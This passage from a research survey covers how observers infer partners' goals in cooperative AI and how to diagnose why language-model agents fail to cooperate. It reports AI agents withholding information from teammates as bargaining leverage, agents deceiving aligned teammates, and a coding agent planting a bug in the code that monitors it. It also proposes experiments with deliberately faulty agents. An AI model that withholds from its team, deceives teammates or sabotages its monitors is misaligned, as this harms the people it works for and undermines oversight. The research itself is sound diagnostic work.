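| The same, without updating on the partner's moves | 37.6 | 95% |
| The same, starting with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 94% |
| Cooks never share a job | 71.6 | 61% |
| Each cook does whatever job it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 57% |

Watching the partner's moves saved only about two timesteps on average. Sensible starting probabilities, which favour jobs that take less time, saved about 15. Watching helped more in teams of three, where it cut the average from 41.3 timesteps to 34.5. Wu and colleagues also found it important when two cooks made a salad that can be assembled in three different orders, in a kitchen where neither could do everything alone.

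Cooks using Bayesian Delegation could also work with unfamiliar AI partners. In an earlier version of the paper (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), two cooks that each chose the quickest job took 71.1 timesteps, but one such cook paired with a cook using Bayesian Delegation took 58.9. Averaged over all the other kinds of partner, however, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 timesteps and the version with equal starting probabilities took 48.8, too small a difference to matter.

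Wu and colleagues then asked 60 people to watch short scenes of two cooks and judge who was doing what. In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter, either so the other cook can plate it or to make way for chopping lettuce. Within a few timesteps, plating becomes the likelier explanation. Bayesian Delegation matched people's judgements more closely than the four alternatives did. The people only watched, so the study doesn't show how well they would cook with such an agent.

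This success doesn't solve the problem of identifying goals, because the method assumes that every cook wants to complete the recipe. A cook trying to spoil the salad would look like one doing some part of the recipe badly. More generally, inverse planning can only choose among the explanations it is given. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* gives the example of two people who share several dishes. A standard model infers that each wanted to try them all, because it cannot represent the relationship that may have led them to share.

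Two systems apply similar ideas to partners whose goal is fairly clear. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an Overcooked agent whose rules can base its next action on what its teammate seems to be doing. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches for people's false beliefs but intervenes only when one hinders them. For example, when David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes it from the refrigerator and gives it to him.

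### Learning how a partner goes wrong

Bayesian Delegation allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who ignores the student's over-optimism might infer that the student likes sleepless nights.

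Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They simulated people who looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, and had them move around small grids in search of rewards. They then trained a neural network to model how each kind of person turned goals into actions, and used it to infer the goals.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. One version of their method also learned from tasks where the researchers knew the person's goal. Another version assumed people are close to rational, so the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted to the person.

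The researchers scored each method by finding the best plan for the goal it had inferred and measuring how much of the highest possible reward that plan earned.

| Method | Average share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the person is rational apart from random mistakes | 80% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
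| Learn the biases from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learn the biases with neither aid | 3% |

The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. When nothing favoured rational explanations, the network could fit people's behaviour and still get their goals almost completely wrong.

Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the network was an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, and the network that had learned from known goals recovered 87 per cent. But the exact planner recovered only 9 per cent for someone who was rational apart from random mistakes. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show which method would suit real people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still concludes that methods relying on behaviour alone need strong assumptions about how goals produce that behaviour.

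Real people also improve as they play, and many participants in Overcooked studies are beginners. A beginner who ignores an onion in the first minute may want soup as much as an expert does. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that an observer can sometimes infer the goal of someone still learning a task, but that in other cases no method can guarantee it.

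### Kitchens that would separate the explanations

An observer can also apply Bayes' rule to whole combinations of goal and belief, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does. But all three explanations for the agent walking past the onion predict the same path, so the observer's probabilities stay the same. To learn more, the observer needs a situation in which the predictions differ.

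Two changes to the kitchen would be enough. In the first, a barrier visibly stops the person from coming back for the onion. In the second, a soup made from the person's onions is ready, another pot is empty, and the game has 15 timesteps left. A new soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, so the team can still earn points only by serving the finished one.

| | Ordinary kitchen | Person cut off from the onion | Soup ready, 15 timesteps left |
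|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned agent** | Goes to the dispenser | Goes to the dispenser | Brings another onion to the empty pot |
| **Agent that misses the signal** | Goes to the dispenser | Picks up the onion | Serves the soup |
| **Agent with no handover routine** | Goes to the dispenser | Goes to the dispenser | Serves the soup |

These predictions depend on the assumption that the agent has the same goal in all three kitchens and chooses sensibly in each. Otherwise, an observer could explain any row by supposing that the agent's goal changes when a barrier appears. A trained agent may also do something that fits none of the rows, such as freezing, because it has never seen a barrier before.

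An observer may not need to distinguish between all three explanations to make useful predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats behaviour as only partial evidence of how an AI system models the world, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. If the agent ignored the onion even when the person couldn't reach it, the observer still can't tell whether the agent is misaligned or has no routine for handovers. Either way, the person should stop passing onions and carry them to the pot.

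## Experiments that separate the causes

If the person stops passing onions and carries them to the pot instead, the team scores better, but this doesn't explain why the agent ignored the passed onions. A developer needs to know why to repair the agent, because changing its reward won't help if it misread the onion on the counter. One way to find out is to correct one possible fault at a time and see whether the score recovers.

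### One fix at a time

The two cooks score 10 if both pass, 8 if both carry and 3 if they differ. Suppose the human passes but the AI agent carries because of a single fault. An agent that misses the signal wrongly predicts that the human will carry. A misaligned agent correctly predicts that the human will pass, but gets a private bonus of 8 points for carrying. An agent with no passing routine also predicts correctly and has the same goal as the human, but has never learned to cook what a partner hands over.

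| Change | Agent that misses the signal | Misaligned agent | Agent with no passing routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tell the agent that the human will pass | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the private bonus | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Teach the agent the passing routine | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Swap in a partner who carries | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Giving the agent the human's plan helps only if the agent would have passed with that information. It doesn't help the misaligned agent, which already had the plan and still gets a higher reward for carrying because of its bonus. Removing the bonus helps only an agent that had one, and teaching the passing routine doesn't help an agent that already has the routine but doesn't use it.

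Swapping in a partner who carries raises the score to 8 whatever the fault, so the rise shows only that the agent fits badly with a human who passes, not why. The swap is still worth trying first, because an agent that did badly even with this partner might be unable to cook. Comparing self-play with cross-play is also a partner swap and has the same limit. An agent that does badly only in cross-play may be sabotaging the game because it was trained to fail with strangers.

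The predictions hold only if the human keeps passing throughout, because a human who gives up and starts carrying raises the score to 8 without any fix. The agent must also treat what it is told as true and choose sensibly between its routines.

Each fix must change only one thing, which is difficult. If a developer teaches an agent the passing routine by having it practise with partners who pass, the agent may also learn to recognise such partners, so the training could also correct a failure to notice signals. An agent told that its partner is passing onions may take this as a fact or as an order to cook them. Removing a trained agent's bonus requires retraining it, which may change its habits as well as its goal.

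### Two faults at once

The table also assumes that each agent has only one fault, so it can fail when two agents have both a private bonus and poor information.

| Agent's faults | Tell it the plan | Remove the bonus | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 8, and believes the human will carry | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Bonus of 2, and thinks the human equally likely to pass or carry | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the larger bonus, neither fix works alone, so a researcher who tried them separately might wrongly conclude that the agent lacks a passing routine. With the smaller bonus, either fix is enough. Removing that bonus solves the problem, but the agent is not misaligned, because it passes even with the bonus once it knows the plan.

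Researchers can catch both cases by testing every combination of fixes. Three fixes, each either on or off, give 2³ = 8 versions of the experiment.

### Ten agents that could share for free

The closest real test of this kind used teams made only of AI agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of one language model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks. A task needs four randomly chosen pieces and earns $10,000 when the agent submits it.

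On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. A directory shows who holds which pieces. An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task and carries no penalty for the sender.

The instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. If *r* is the revenue from a task and *x*ᵢₜ is the number of tasks that agent *i* submits in round *t*, the agent's own revenue and the group's revenue are

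*R*ᵢ = Σₜ *r* *x*ᵢₜ  and  *W* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ

Sending a piece can raise *W* but doesn't change the sender's own revenue. The researchers call this the instruction-utility gap. An agent that follows its instructions should always share, while an agent that cares only about its own revenue has no reason to share or withhold. The misaligned agent in the kitchen needed a bonus of more than 7 points before it would choose against the team, but here even a slight preference for keeping information could lead a self-interested agent to withhold it.

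The best policy is simple. Agents request everything they lack in one round, answer every request they receive, and submit their tasks by the next round. Ten agents with two tasks each can then finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which is the experiment's ceiling.

They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so they only had to send what others asked for and submit their own tasks. In the other, the system truthfully fulfilled every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit. The table shows each model's average over five runs, as a percentage of the ceiling.

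| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |

o3 came close to the ceiling when fulfilment was automated, so it could evidently request pieces and submit tasks. Automating requests instead did not improve its performance. The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the job but withhold information from the other agents.

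Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from automated requests than from automated fulfilment. It shared almost everything when asked, and its shortfall came mostly from its own requests, which may have been late or incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem more severely.

### What the agents wrote

Each agent also had to write down its private thoughts every round. The researchers searched 8,807 of these for signs of deliberate withholding, using patterns that matched phrases about leverage, bargaining power or keeping information back. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts and 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

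The rules don't mention a market, yet o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini proposed a direct swap with another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to answer other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

These thoughts are good evidence that o3 treated the task as a negotiation, but weaker evidence of why. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it.

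The search found language of this kind in only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's thoughts, although the model completed just 27 tasks on average in the runs the researchers searched. If o3-mini was withholding information on purpose, it almost never wrote about it.

### Three remedies

The researchers tried three changes to the original set-up. The first gave agents an explicit protocol, which was to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earned. The third hid the list of every agent's revenue, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, in case comparisons were making agents compete.

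The table shows the average number of tasks completed, out of a possible 204 or so.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Comparisons hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
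| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been indifferent to helping. The two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily, gained little or nothing from it. The researchers conclude that small bonuses help models that don't cooperate, whereas explicit protocols help models that don't know how to do the task.

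### Unwilling, or mistaken about the game

An agent that withholds information may have a goal other than the team's revenue, or it may have misunderstood its situation. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues make the same distinction about a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming or confused, and each cause needs a different fix.

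The effect of the explicit protocol is hard to explain by unwillingness alone. The protocol didn't change what any agent earned, so it should have had little effect on an agent that understood the game and preferred to withhold. Yet it raised o3's output by 83 per cent and GPT-5-mini's by 99 per cent. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The paper classes GPT-5-mini as unwilling to cooperate in one section and as lacking competence in another.

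One could reply that the protocol changed what the agents wanted, because a language model told to send information may simply obey. But o3's figures suggest that its gain came from elsewhere. With the protocol, the share of requests that o3 answered truthfully fell slightly, from 60 to 57 per cent. What rose was the share of completable tasks that it submitted, from 45 to 73 per cent. The protocol seems to have helped o3 mainly to finish its own work. (The share of requests answered is an imperfect measure of willingness, since an agent that asks three holders for the same piece needs only one reply.)

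Unsubmitted tasks also complicate the main experiment. When the system made the requests, agents still had to submit their tasks, and o3 submitted 43 per cent of those it could have completed, o3-mini 61 per cent and GPT-5-mini 70.5 per cent. All three submitted nearly everything when the system fulfilled their requests. Their low scores with automated requests therefore reflect unsubmitted tasks as well as withholding.

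The strangest result came from o3-mini, whose score fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the ceiling when its requests were automated, although being asked for more information gives an agent no new reason to refuse. In the original set-up, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests, according to the main results. (Another table gives 70.5 per cent for what appear to be the same runs.) With requests automated, it still answered 77 per cent. Messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23, so the agents may have lost track of their work because they received so many requests. That would be a failure to notice or keep up, which could explain the drop without any unwillingness to help.

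o3 may also have misunderstood what sending a piece involved. In one of its thoughts, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". The printed instructions never state that a sender keeps its copy. An agent could have worked this out, because in a printed example of what an agent saw, the pieces it had sent are still listed among its holdings. But the same list leaves out two pieces it had received, so the display may have been confusing if real agents saw one like it.

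This misunderstanding can't explain everything. An agent starts with about 10 of the 100 pieces, and its two tasks call for at most 8, so on average it needs fewer than one of the pieces it holds (8 × 10/100 = 0.8). Even if sending a piece meant losing it, an agent working for the group's success should have given away the other nine.

It might still have kept them if it believed that the others would share only in exchange for something. All ten agents were copies of the same model, so they could all have ended up waiting for another agent to send first. They would then have the same goal but a bad convention. A bonus for sending could break this deadlock even if no agent was selfish, either by rewarding an agent for going first or by drawing attention to requests.

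Agents can deceive each other even when their goals don't conflict. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation with no mention of deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived each other in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for agents in competition.

The case that o3 was unwilling to cooperate is still fairly strong, because it often wrote about leverage and gained a lot from the bonus. But it is not conclusive, because an agent that wanted to help the team but mistook the task for a market would do much the same. The evidence is against this explanation for o3-mini and mixed for GPT-5-mini.

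In a further test, researchers could tell the agents that senders keep their copies and that nobody needs anything in return, without changing the goal or the payoffs. In another, they could place one o3 agent among nine programs that always share. If o3 still withheld in both tests, a mistaken view of the game would be a much less plausible explanation.

### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with late-2026 models. van Erven's *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* repeated a different test of cooperation among language models. Older models benefited significantly when the prompt spelled out the limits they had to respect, while newer ones coped better when those limits were only implied. If the same holds for free sharing, newer models should be less likely to misread the situation.

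*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rerun, though it also involves only AI agents. It tests 19 models on a teamwork benchmark. Each model first attempts a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where a scripted teammate behaves well, and finally in a team where that teammate creates a problem. The benchmark scores a model only on tasks it solved alone, so inability to do the task can't explain its failures. Every model scored between 20 and 47 points lower once the teammate created a problem.

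Some tasks measure whether a model helps without being asked. In one, the model works in a university purchasing team when a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, about a patient with a latex allergy, Opus helped and Astra didn't.

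These failures look much more like missed signals than refusals. In 88 of the 91 failures in a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need. It acted in 73 of the 76 runs where it did notice. Three of the models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on quiet days but only 72 per cent on busy ones, when routine items kept arriving. That fits the suggestion that o3-mini did worse because it had too many requests to handle, though the tasks are very different.

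Some failures happen even though the model notices the problem. When a teammate pushed for a worse deal in a negotiation, the strongest models usually objected and then gave in. The researchers also can't always tell whether a model noticed a problem. In their larger analysis of all 19 models, they counted a problem as noticed only if the model's messages showed it, so an agent that saw a need and silently ignored it would count as having missed it.

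*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing one fix at a time, again with only AI agents. Two of the four agents in each game had to multiply or add two numbers, but each could work out only one of them. In one game, one agent could calculate 39 and the other 34, and both needed the product, 1,326. Each agent could store notes in a place where the others could also read and write, but its instructions didn't reveal that the others had access.

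When GPT-6 Astra agents shared the store, both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 games. When each had a private store that looked exactly the same, they never did. A second, separately built version of the experiment gave 47 and 0.

The researchers then removed a clause that told agents to check the workspace again before submitting. The number of games in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1, in both versions. Every agent with a partner still looked at the workspace at the start, when it was empty. Nearly all of them looked again after their partner had written something when the clause was included, but none did without it. Removing the clause also affected whether agents wrote down their own results, which they then did in only about half of the games.

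Claude Sonnet 5 agents almost never succeeded when the store started empty. When the researchers put the partner's number in it beforehand, the agents succeeded in 48 of 50 games in one version and all 50 in the other. The agents could clearly use a partner's result, so they usually failed because their partners seldom wrote one down. Changing what was in the store changed the agents' answers, which shows what Lowe and colleagues call positive listening. Counting how often the agents read the store would not have shown this.

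### A proposal for people and AI agents in Overcooked

A similar experiment could test human-AI teams. The design that follows is a proposal, and its numbers are for planning only.

Paleja and colleagues' Optional Collaboration kitchen would suit this experiment because cooks there can score more by exchanging ingredients than by working separately. Each participant would first practise passing ingredients with a scripted partner, then be told to keep passing them when playing with the AI agent. Payment would depend only on the team's score.

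Asking people to keep passing onions is artificial, but without that instruction many would start carrying them once they saw their onions go unused. In the cooks' table, this change would shrink the difference between a repaired agent and a faulty one from 7 points to 2. Since the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, the experiment would need about (7/2)² ≈ 12 times as many people.

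The AI agent would be a program with separate parts for working out what the partner is doing, choosing a routine and carrying it out. Language models can already write good Overcooked policies as code, as Chirra and colleagues found, and researchers can change one part of a program without retraining the rest. They would make three faulty copies:

- **Missed signal:** the agent always concludes that its partner is carrying.
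- **Misalignment:** the agent earns a private bonus for carrying, large enough that it carries even when it knows the person is passing.
- **No passing routine:** the agent has no instructions for using what a partner hands over.

Each copy would first play with a scripted partner that carries. The researchers would keep only agents that can do the job under favourable conditions, as Wu and colleagues did. Each participant would then play with one of the faulty copies in all eight combinations of the three fixes: giving it a correct report of the person's routine, removing its bonus and installing the passing routine. The order of the games would vary between participants, so that practice didn't favour any combination.

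To estimate how many people this takes, let δ be the average change in score that a fix should produce, and σ the standard deviation of that change across participants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change while testing three fixes, each faulty copy needs about

*n* = (2.39 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

participants. If δ is half of σ, that comes to 42. Rounding up to 48 lets equal numbers of people play in each of eight different orders, for a total of 144 people across the three copies.

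The researchers would record the score, how many of the person's passed ingredients ended up in a served soup, and whether the person actually kept passing. In a few extra games, they would give the agent a false report that the person was carrying. A repaired agent that relies on the report should go back to carrying. If it doesn't, something else about receiving a report must have improved its play.

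A second group of researchers would then receive agents with hidden faults, some with two, and try to identify the faults from the scores alone. If they failed with these deliberately planted faults, they would have little reason to trust the method on trained agents.

Trained agents would need further controls. Suppose researchers suspect that an agent trained by fictitious co-play ignores handovers because of its reward. They could retrain one copy with a corrected reward and another with the old reward, using the same practice partners and training time for both. If both copies began to use the person's onions, the extra practice would be a better explanation than the reward. To teach the passing routine without also teaching the agent to recognize when a partner is passing, they could give it that information during practice, then withhold it when the agent plays with people. An agent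 that cooked the onions only when told its partner was passing would have learned the routine but still be missing the signal.
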